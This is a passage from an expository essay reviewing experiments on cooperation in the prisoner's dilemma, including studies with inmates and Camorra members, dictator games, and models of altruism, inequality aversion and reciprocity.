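The women who chose second knew what their partner had done. In both groups, about 60% of those whose partner had cooperated also cooperated, giving up two points that they could have taken safely. When the partner had defected, all but one of the women defected. A selfish woman would have defected in both situations, and a woman whose altruism weight was above one third would have cooperated in both. Most of these women were instead conditional cooperators, and the inmates were no less willing than the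 students to reciprocate cooperation.

The second movers' behaviour also affects what a selfish first mover should do. If 60% of partners return cooperation, cooperating earns 4.6 points on average, and defecting earns about 3. Cooperating earns more whenever more than a third of partners will reciprocate. The students may therefore have cooperated at a higher rate because they expected reciprocity, not because they were kinder. Lange offered a similar explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners*, saying that a student knows other students are probably like her, but an inmate may find the people around her harder to read and fear being exploited.

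### Camorra members and ordinary inmates

The Camorra is made up of about a hundred competing families in and around Naples. *Cooperation, Punishment and Organized Crime* (Nese, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2016) compared 129 imprisoned Camorra members with 109 inmates who did not belong to any mafia-type organisation and 109 students from the same region. The ordinary inmates came from a different prison and were serving time for crimes against property, while the Camorra group also included men convicted of homicide and drug dealing. Everyone played anonymously with someone from their own group, though a Camorra member's partner could belong to a rival family.

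Each player had 10 tokens and could keep them or send them to the other player, who received three times as many. The payoffs were T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0, with each token worth 30 cents. Subtracting one from each of the German payoffs and multiplying by five gives these numbers, so the two experiments used the same game on different scales.

Some participants played this game, and others played a version with a third person who could punish them. The percentages who cooperated were:

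| | Camorra members | Students | Ordinary inmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain game** | 87% | 68% | 50% |
| **With a possible punisher** | 65% | 35% | 67% |

In the plain game, Camorra members cooperated significantly more than students or ordinary inmates. Students and ordinary inmates did not differ significantly, and the sample sizes and percentages imply that only about 40 people from each of those two groups played this version. Nese and colleagues cite Khadjavi and Lange as also finding inmates less cooperative than students, but the German inmates in that study cooperated more than the students.

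Loyalty would explain the Camorra's 87%, even if it were not very strong. Betraying the other player earned 10 more tokens than cooperating, whatever that player did, so a member who would pay more than €3 to avoid betraying a fellow member should always cooperate.

The third person in the other version had 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 on each player, and each token spent took three away from that player. This is how many tokens the third person spent on average, with the share who spent anything in brackets:

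| Player punished | Camorra members | Students | Ordinary inmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defected against a cooperator** | 9.7 (96%) | 6.1 (57%) | 6.7 (67%) |
| **Defected against a defector** | 1.8 (39%) | 1.5 (43%) | 1.8 (41%) |
| **Cooperated with a defector** | 0.5 (9%) | 0 | 4.4 (52%) |
| **Cooperated with a cooperator** | 2.9 (46%) | 0 | 1.6 (15%) |

Nearly every Camorra member paid to punish a traitor, and few punished the victim. Half of the ordinary inmates punished the victim too. Nese and colleagues think these inmates were penalising people for being naive enough to trust, and describe the group's behaviour as opportunistic. As further support, they note that ordinary inmates cooperated more when a punisher was present, although the increase was not statistically significant.

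A selfish third person would have spent nothing, because punishing brought no reward. Yet two-thirds of the ordinary inmates gave up some of their own money to hurt someone who had taken advantage of a cooperator. Their motives may have been harsh, but they weren't self-interested in the sense the police story requires.

Camorra members cooperated less when somebody could punish them, even though punishment made betrayal unprofitable. A member who betrayed a cooperator kept about 11 of his 40 tokens on average, while one who cooperated with a cooperator kept about 21 of his 30. Nese and colleagues interpret the drop as a rejection of outside rules, and report that it was larger among members who believed more strongly that people control their own lives. But the students' cooperation dropped even further, so resentment of an outside judge is not unique to organised crime.

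The researchers also asked participants to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 4. Students agreed much more than inmates that people should take revenge for wrongs (an average of 3.1, against about 1.6 in both groups of inmates), yet inmates punished more often. Nese and colleagues suspect that inmates gave the answers their rehabilitation courses encourage. Ordinary inmates also agreed the most that it is good to cooperate, but cooperated the least in the plain game.

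### Giving when nothing comes back

A player in a prisoner's dilemma, especially a conditional cooperator, may defect out of distrust. The dictator game removes that reason because the person who receives the money makes no decision.

Birkeland, Cappelen and colleagues (2013), in *An experimental study of prosocial motivation among criminals*, ran it with 187 men in a prison near Bergen in Norway and 173 men chosen at random from the local population. They had 1,000 kroner to divide, about $175, which is a lot for this kind of experiment. The prisoners gave 37% on average to other prisoners and 34% to men outside. The men outside gave similar amounts, with no significant difference between the groups, and neither group favoured its own members.

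People may behave differently in prison than at home, so Birkeland and colleagues also used an internet experiment with Danish adults, whose choices Statistics Denmark matched to official criminal records. The 34 participants who had received a prison sentence gave 31% of their money, and the rest gave 34%. With so few former prisoners, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. When people fined by a court were grouped with the former prisoners, that group gave 33% and the rest gave 34%.

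In *At the Mercy of the Prisoner Next Door*, Chmura, Engel and colleagues (2010) asked 58 young men in the German prison at Adelsheim each to divide €5 between himself and an anonymous fellow inmate. Of the 58, 38 gave something. The average gift was 29% of the money, compared with 28% across 616 earlier versions of this game in many populations.

*At the Mercy of a Prisoner*, a later paper by Chmura, Engel and Englerth, added 62 more inmates and separated the outsiders into students and non-students. The inmates gave more than students but less than non-students of about their own age. Only 9% of those non-students kept everything, compared with more than a third of the inmates. The prisoner's dilemma experiments in Lower Saxony and Campania both compared inmates with students, so the inmates might have seemed more selfish beside non-students of their own age.

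The Adelsheim inmates gave about 27% to a fellow inmate and 38% to a charity, so they were not generous only to other prisoners. Chmura and colleagues also checked whether men convicted of property crimes, who had taken things for themselves, were less generous than men convicted of violence. In the first group of 58, the violent offenders gave more, but in the second they gave slightly less, so the type of crime did not reliably predict generosity.

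Two other comparisons found inmates more generous than people outside prison. Gummerum and Hanoch (2012), in *Altruism Behind Bars*, compared 50 male inmates with 50 other people of the same age. Chen, Cingl and colleagues (2022), in *Inmates' Knowledge, Perceptions, and Preferences*, compared 489 men in 15 Czech prisons with 160 students, using postage stamps, an unofficial currency in prison. The Czech inmates gave away more than the students but trusted other people less.

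That combination could easily look like selfishness in a prisoner's dilemma, because even a generous inmate may defect if they expect the other player to defect.

### Offenders who cooperated less

The clearest evidence that offenders cooperate less comes from an Alabama study, *Individuals in the criminal justice system show differences in cooperative behaviour* (Clark, Thorne and colleagues, 2014). It compared 83 offenders who were under supervision in the community, for instance on probation or parole, with 41 other people from the same city. Each played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The offenders cooperated 35% of the time, and the others 46%.

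Each participant played against a researcher, who cooperated in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. A participant who always defected would earn 14 points, and one who cooperated until the last round would earn 32. A participant who wanted only money and worked out the researcher's strategy would therefore have cooperated in nine of the ten rounds. The offenders' lower cooperation cost them money, as they averaged 22.5 points against 24.1, so it is better evidence of mistrust than of selfishness. Clark and colleagues suggest that guarded play may be sensible in a rough neighbourhood or a jail.

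For *Rehabilitation and social behavior*, Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues had 105 inmates in Greece play the prisoner's dilemma with Khadjavi and Lange's payoffs. Inmates cooperated less with outsiders than with other inmates, and those who had been in prison longer cooperated less with outsiders. But when the researchers first asked inmates to reflect on their time in prison, the inmates cooperated much more with outsiders and the difference disappeared. Since a few minutes' reflection changed their behaviour so much, it probably doesn't come from a fixed criminal character.

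Reminders can also make inmates behave worse. Balafoutas and colleagues describe a Swiss experiment by Cohn, Maréchal and Noll in which inmates could lie about coin tosses for money. They cheated more after questions that reminded them of their criminal identity, while a similar reminder had no such effect on people who were not criminals. A police cell is a very strong reminder of that identity, stronger than most of the laboratory games provide.

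Inmates also differ from one another, and some do resemble the prisoners in the police story. In Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, the Greek inmates who defected scored higher than those who cooperated on a questionnaire about traits such as manipulating others and not caring about them. But after reviewing earlier experiments, the researchers conclude that inmates are not consistently more or less cooperative or generous than other people.

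### What a few euros can show

The Italian experimenters paid €12 to €15 on average, a little more than an inmate could spend in the prison canteen in a day. A man who gives up €3 for a stranger from another clan might still inform on him to avoid ten years in prison. Even the Norwegian stakes are small compared with a prison sentence, and no ethics committee would let researchers run the experiment with real prison time.

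Larger stakes don't necessarily favour betrayal, because the harm to the other player grows too. If every payoff is multiplied by a thousand, the altruism thresholds stay the same. But a fixed dislike of betraying people matters less as the reward increases. So if the Camorra members cooperated out of a modest sense of loyalty, their high cooperation is weak evidence of what they would do in the police story, and it is somewhat better evidence if they cared about the other player's winnings.

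Some of the difference between 50% and 87% could also reflect who volunteered. Nese and colleagues say money was an important attraction for the ordinary inmates. The Camorra members had another reason to come, because the sessions replaced courses and meetings with psychologists that they disliked and gave them more time out of their cells. In Norway more than 90% of the prisoners accepted the invitation, so the results there are harder to explain by who volunteered.

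Khadjavi and Lange acknowledged that inmates were more likely than students to meet other participants afterwards, and Lange thought that people survive better in prison if they cooperate. The choices were anonymous, but inmates may still follow habits they learned where betrayal has consequences. The Italian prisons often move inmates between cells, Camorra members most of all, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. All the players in Lower Saxony were women, and most people in prison are men, so that experiment can't settle what male inmates would do.

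"We have tested prisoners, not criminals," Chmura and colleagues write. This could matter if real deals shorten the sentences of people who testify, as they do in the police story, because prisons would then hold more of the people who refused to inform and fewer of those who took the deal. Camorra members who had become informers are particularly unlikely to have been held in the same unit as the men they had informed on.

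### Offers to real suspects

Unlike the prisoners in the story, real suspects can usually consult a lawyer, who may talk to the other suspect's lawyer and can get an offer in writing. The lawyer can give the client a better idea of what the other suspect is doing. But as Parfit's example of the two lawyers showed, a lawyer whose duty is to one client doesn't remove the dilemma.

Prosecutors can also approach suspects one after another. In the usual story, if A answers first and B learns the answer, two selfish prisoners still both testify. But suppose B is like the women in Lower Saxony and has a 60% chance of staying silent if A does. A can then expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 years in prison by keeping silent, compared with two years by testifying, since A can expect B to testify as well. Even a selfish A would do slightly better by keeping silent.

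A prosecutor who needs only one witness can prevent this by giving the deal only to the first prisoner who accepts. If A is asked first and accepts, A goes free and B serves three years. If A refuses, B gets the same offer, and A serves one year if B refuses too or three if B accepts. If A thinks B would accept, accepting first spares A three years and gives B three, so A will refuse only if A values B's freedom as much as their own, whereas half as much was enough in the usual story.

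Real informers also find it harder to avoid reprisals than players in an experiment do. An experimenter can promise inmates that nobody will find out what they chose, but a witness in a trial normally has to be identified. Witness protection reduces the danger, but witnesses have to leave home and may never see old friends again.

Rewards and penalties do influence some criminals. Nese and colleagues say that the Italian state's policy of rewarding Mafia informants, adopted in the 1980s, was a powerful way to undermine the code of silence. Khadjavi's *Deterrence Works for Criminals* found that the threat of punishment discouraged inmates of a German prison from stealing in an experimental game, much as it discouraged students. But people who respond to a large reward or penalty aren't necessarily purely self-interested. Kuhn's bank robbers testify even though they may care about each other.

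Being a criminal is a poor sign that someone will play selfishly. In the plain game, 44% of the German inmates, half of the ordinary Italian inmates and 13% of the Camorra members made the selfish choice, compared with 63% of the German students. These experiments give no reason to expect the prisoners in Tucker's story to be more selfish than students.

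## When people cooperate in experiments, is altruism the reason?

When strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once for money, usually between about 30% and 60% of them cooperate. Some may be altruists who care enough about the other player's payoff to make cooperating worthwhile. But people might also cooperate because they misunderstand the game, expect the other player to cooperate and don't want to take advantage, or want to repay kindness. Cooperation rates alone don't show which reasons apply, so researchers have varied what players feel, expect and know about each other.

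### How often people cooperate

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students at the University of Nottingham and online workers each play eight different prisoner's dilemmas. The players learned no results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers each played only one of the eight games. The second column of this table shows the altruism weight a player would need in order to cooperate if they thought the other player was equally likely to cooperate or defect. The other columns show the percentages who cooperated.

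| T, R, P, S | Weight needed | Students | Online workers | Online workers who played once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.26 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.32 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.41 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.44 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.62 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.70 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.72 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
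| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.77 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

The students cooperated most in the games that require the least altruism and least in the games that require the most, as we would expect of altruists. But ranking the eight games by how hard it is to cooperate gives exactly the same order for people who dislike unequal results. Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only a little, would produce a similar pattern too.

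Cooperation depended most reliably on R − P, how much more each player gets when both cooperate than when both defect. Among people who played once, about 59% cooperated when this difference was 300 points and about 52% when it was 100. A larger temptation to defect reduced cooperation only among people who played all eight games, perhaps because they noticed it changing. The loss from cooperating with a defector made no clear difference.

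*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), an earlier and larger comparison, gave a different answer. It combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the loss from cooperating when the other player defects best explained how cooperation varied between one-shot games. Writing for LSE, Mengel concluded that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games in her data that people had played once or with changing partners. Only 36 were prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation also gave the highest total payoff. In those games, neither the loss nor the temptation to defect had a significant effect, although an effect could easily go undetected in so few games.

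*Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 2,340 results from prisoner's dilemmas and similar group games, also found more cooperation when the players' interests conflicted less. Whether the players earned anything from the game made no clear difference. Together, all the features the researchers recorded, including the chance to talk or punish, explained only about an eighth of the variation in cooperation.

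### Making players feel for each other

One way to test whether altruism causes cooperation is to increase people's altruism and see whether they cooperate more. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Batson and Tecia Moran did this with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Some participants read a note, supposedly from the other player, who was upset because a relationship had just ended. The experimenters asked some readers to stay objective and others to imagine how the writer felt. Those who imagined her feelings cooperated more.

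When participants cooperated after reading a note from the other player, they may have done so because the note made them expect her to cooperate, or because they felt more concern for her. In 2001, Batson and Nadia Ahmad removed the first possibility by telling participants, before they chose, that the other player had already defected. Of the women who received no note, 5% cooperated, compared with 10% of those who read the note objectively and 45% of those who imagined the writer's feelings.

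A woman who cooperated in that situation reduced her own winnings to increase those of someone who had just defected against her. Altruism is the simplest explanation, because she had no kindness to repay, no hope that the other player would cooperate, and no prospect of an equal result.

The experiment had only 60 women in three groups, so the 45% is nine people. The other player did not exist, and some participants may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to be kind. The results suggest that people rarely feel this much concern for a stranger unprompted. Without the sad note and the instruction to imagine the writer's feelings, hardly anyone cooperated with a defector, and even with both, more than half of the women defected.

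### Changing the name of the game

In an experiment published in 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma several times with the same partner. They told some pairs it was called the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game. In the first round, about two-thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were the same. The researchers had also asked people who knew the students to pick out those most likely to cooperate or defect, but their choices did not help predict how the students played.

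The name could have changed how much the students wanted to cooperate or what they expected their partners to do. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and their colleagues separated these possibilities in 2012. They also found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both players chose at once. But the difference disappeared when only one player controlled their own choice, and also when one player moved first and the other saw the move.

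If the word "Community" had made people kinder, or made them feel worse about betraying someone, it should have had an effect in all of these versions. But it mattered only when each player had to guess what the other would do. Ellingsen and his colleagues concluded that the name helps players coordinate by shaping what they expect of each other.

Gächter and colleagues found signs of the same thing. They asked each player how likely the other was to cooperate, and players certain the other would cooperate were 43 to 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players certain the other would defect. Since people answered on the same screen as they made their choice, some may have given an answer that justified that choice. The game's options were labelled A and B at random, and most people who played only once seem to have expected the other player to pick A, whatever the payoffs.

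The largest experiment on cooperation so far also suggests that people's expectations of others matter. *Homo cooperans* (2026) covers 101,123 people in 125 countries, each matched with a stranger from their own country. Each person could take $100 or $70, and if both took $70, another $400 went to fighting climate change (University of Bonn, *Most people cooperate*, 2026). Worldwide, 69% took the $70, but people expected only 47% of others to do so. Those who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate, and more altruistic people also cooperated more. Telling some participants that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem raised both their expectations and their cooperation.

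This game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two selfish players would both defect and get $100 each, the best result for both. The cooperators were giving to people outside the game. Someone who thinks there is a 47% chance that the other player will cooperate gives up $30 to add an average of $188 to the donation, so valuing each donated dollar at 16 cents is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. The 69% cooperation rate therefore doesn't show that as many people would cooperate in a game where a stranger gets the benefit. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate ranged from 28% to 92% across countries.

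### What people do when they know the other's choice

In a game where one player moves first, the second mover doesn't have to guess what the first will do. In the German prison experiment, most of the women who moved second were conditional cooperators, meaning they chose to cooperate if the first mover cooperated and to defect if she defected.

A much more detailed experiment is described in Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*. They used the same eight games as in the table above, and asked students and online workers what they would do if the first mover cooperated and what they would do if the first mover defected. There are four possible pairs of answers, and these are the percentages who gave each, averaged over the games:

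| Second mover's plan | Online workers | Students | A motive that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 45% | 53% | Self-interest |
| **Cooperate only with a cooperator** | 38% | 37% | Dislike of unequal results, or reciprocity |
| **Always cooperate** | 12% | 7% | Strong altruism, or a sense of duty |
| **Cooperate only with a defector** | 5% | 3% | Moderate altruism in some games |

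The last plan suits moderate altruists, perverse as it looks, in games where cooperating with a defector takes less altruism than cooperating with a cooperator. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 produce such a game, and so do payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 90. In the second game, cooperating takes an altruism weight of at least 0.18 against a defector and 0.73 against a cooperator, so an altruist with a weight of ½ should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator.

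In the three of the eight games with thresholds in this order, no altruism weight would lead someone to cooperate only with cooperators, yet between 27% and 39% of people planned to do so. Hardly anyone planned to cooperate only with defectors, and the proportion who did was not systematically higher in the games where altruists should have done so.

In the other five games, an altruist with a weight between the thresholds would cooperate only with cooperators. Conditional cooperation averaged 41% in those games, compared with 31% to 33% in the three games where altruism can't explain it. Even if altruism explains the whole difference, it accounts for only about a quarter of the conditional cooperation in the five games.

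People also didn't stick to one plan. Only 13% of the online workers and 10% of the students were conditional cooperators in all eight games, while 13% and 19%, respectively, defected throughout. Most of the others cooperated more often when defecting would gain them less or cost the first mover more. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation depends on what people care about and the payoffs they face, rather than being a fixed trait.

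Some older evidence doesn't fit any of these motives. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported that 3% of players cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Someone who would defect in either case has no reason to cooperate just because they don't know which case they are in. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people act as if cooperating could make the other player more likely to cooperate, which resembles Amadae's Platonic Reasoner. Their players rewarded cooperation much less often than the German women or Baader and colleagues' participants did, so the size of this effect probably varies a good deal between experiments.

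### Disliking unequal results

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that some people care about how their payoff compares with other people's. In their model, players lose utility when they get less than the other player, and also, though no more strongly, when they get more:

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the player is behind) − β × (how far the player is ahead).

At most one of the two gaps applies at a time. The weight α (alpha) measures how much the player minds being behind, and β (beta) measures how much the player minds being ahead. β is never larger than α and is always less than 1.

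Suppose the other player cooperates. If you cooperate too, you both get R and there is no gap, so your utility is R. If you defect, you get T and are ahead by T − S, so your utility is T − β(T − S). You do at least as well by cooperating if

β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S).

If the other player defects, defecting too gives you both P, again with no gap. Cooperating gives you S and puts you behind by T − S, so your utility is S − α(T − S). This is at most S, which is lower than P, so you defect however much you dislike inequality.

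If both players' β is above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, and if it is below, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Silence can never become dominant, though it does for prisoners with enough altruism, and the game can never become chicken. In the usual police story, the threshold for β is ⅓. Two prisoners who both mind being ahead more than that would keep silent if they trusted each other and testify if they didn't.

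When you are ahead, disliking inequality works just like altruism. Subtracting β from your own payoff for each unit of the gap gives your payoff a weight of 1 − β and the other player's a weight of β. A β of ⅓ therefore means caring half as much about the other player as about yourself, which matches the altruism threshold of ½ in the police story. The two motives differ when you are behind, because an altruist still welcomes the other's gains, while someone who dislikes inequality resents them. The choice after a defection therefore helps distinguish the two motives, and people's refusal to cooperate with defectors is evidence against altruism but not against Fehr and Schmidt's model.

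The model does less well at predicting how many people will cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt suggested, based on earlier experiments with other games, that about 30% of people have a β of zero, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. In the four games where Baader and colleagues set T at 600, the threshold is between 0.17 and 0.24, so the model predicts that 70% of second movers will cooperate with a cooperator. Only 36% to 48% were conditional cooperators, and adding the tenth or so who always cooperated still leaves the total below 70%. In the games with T at 800, the threshold is between 0.38 and 0.48 and the model predicts 40%, which is much nearer to what people did.

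Baader and colleagues then measured these weights for individual people in a laboratory experiment. Each second mover decided in 64 games whether to cooperate with a cooperator. For the 70 people whose choices varied enough to measure, the average weight was 0.41 on the first mover's payoff and 0.59 on their own. The first movers, who could only end up level or behind, gave the second mover's payoff an average weight of −0.11. People therefore seem to care a good deal about someone who has less than they do, and on average slightly begrudge someone who has more. Some first movers, however, gave the other's payoff a positive weight even when they were behind.

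### Repaying kindness

Altruists and people who dislike inequality care only about who gets what. In a model the economist Matthew Rabin published in 1993, people also want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not.

Rabin measures kindness by comparing what you give the other player with what you could have given. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives them the higher of the two amounts, which scores ½, and defecting gives them the lower, which scores −½. Your utility is then

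own payoff + the other's kindness × (1 + your kindness).

If the other player cooperates, their kindness is ½. Cooperating then adds ½ × 1½ = ¾ to your payoff, and defecting adds ½ × ½ = ¼, so you cooperate if T − R is no more than ½. If the other player defects, their kindness is −½. Cooperating then takes away ¾ and defecting takes away ¼, so you defect even if it earns you nothing extra. If T − R is less than ½, two players like this are in a stag hunt.

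The kindness terms stay the same size however much money is involved, so they matter less as the stakes rise, as a fixed dislike of betraying people would.

Experimenters can separate reciprocity from a dislike of inequality by taking away the first mover's choice. If the first mover is made to cooperate, the second mover has no kindness to repay, but the payoffs are the same. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith tried this in 2003 with payoffs of 30, 25, 20 and 15, which are evenly spaced like those of the police story. About two-thirds of second movers passed up the extra 5 when the first mover had chosen to trust them. Only a third did when the first mover had no alternative. Dislike of inequality can explain why that third cooperated, but not the difference between the two groups.

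Baader and colleagues found much less reciprocity. They reasoned that cooperating is kinder when the first mover could have secured a large P by defecting, so second movers who repay kindness should weigh the first mover's payoff differently as P changes. Only four of the 68 people they could test did so. But in this test, someone who repays all cooperation equally, regardless of P, would be mistaken for someone who cares about people with less. The experiment also included no unkind acts to punish, and other research suggests that people repay harm more readily than kindness.

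### Mistakes

Some cooperation could come from players who haven't understood that defecting earns them more. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported that players in a group version of the game matched computers' contributions much as they matched other people's. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so neither concern nor gratitude can explain why players matched the computers.

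*Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (2024) uses a similar idea. Some players in a prisoner's dilemma experiment met bots that always cooperated, and the experimenters told only some of these players about the bots. Confused players should cooperate equally often either way, but players who care about others should cooperate less if they know they are playing with a machine. The results support neither explanation on its own. People leaned towards cooperation but sometimes took the chance to earn more.

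Baader and colleagues made confusion less likely by asking participants questions about the payoffs before they chose. In 16 of the 64 laboratory games, they set T at 400, 100 points below R, so that a selfish second mover should cooperate. Second movers did so 97% of the time, giving up 100 points by defecting in only about 3% of cases. If cooperation in the other games were the same kind of mistake, it should have been about as rare when defecting earned 100 points more. It was far more common, and 20% of second movers still cooperated even when defecting would have doubled their payoff from 500 to 1,000.

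One model assumes that people care only about their own money but sometimes make mistakes. It correctly predicted 80% of the choices made by the 70 people whose weights could be measured. Adding concern for the other player raised this to 89%. Self-interest and mistakes therefore explain many of the choices, but most of these people also cared about the other player.

### How much cooperation is altruism?

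We can use the second movers' plans to estimate how much each motive contributes when both players choose at once. In the eight games that Gächter and colleagues ran, students cooperated 37% of the time on average and online workers 49%. Baader and colleagues' second movers came from the same two populations and faced the same payoffs. In that study, 7% of the students' plans and 12% of the online workers' plans were to cooperate whatever the other player did.

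If people have the same motives in both experiments, unconditional cooperators account for about a fifth of the students' cooperation and a quarter of the online workers'. That share includes people who cooperate out of altruism, from a sense of duty or by mistake. Most of the rest must come from conditional cooperators who expect the other player to cooperate. Some of these conditional cooperators may also be altruists, in the games where the thresholds allow it.

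This estimate is rough, since the people were different and a few may cooperate only when they expect the other to defect. It also doesn't show how many conditional cooperators dislike being ahead and how many are repaying kindness. The evidence on this conflicts. Baader and colleagues' measurements favour dislike of being ahead, while McCabe, Rigdon and Smith's experiment suggests that as much as half of the cooperation that follows trust is repayment.

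Conditional cooperators aren't self-interested, because they turn down money they could safely take. But their concern for the other player depends on how that player behaves, unlike an altruist's.
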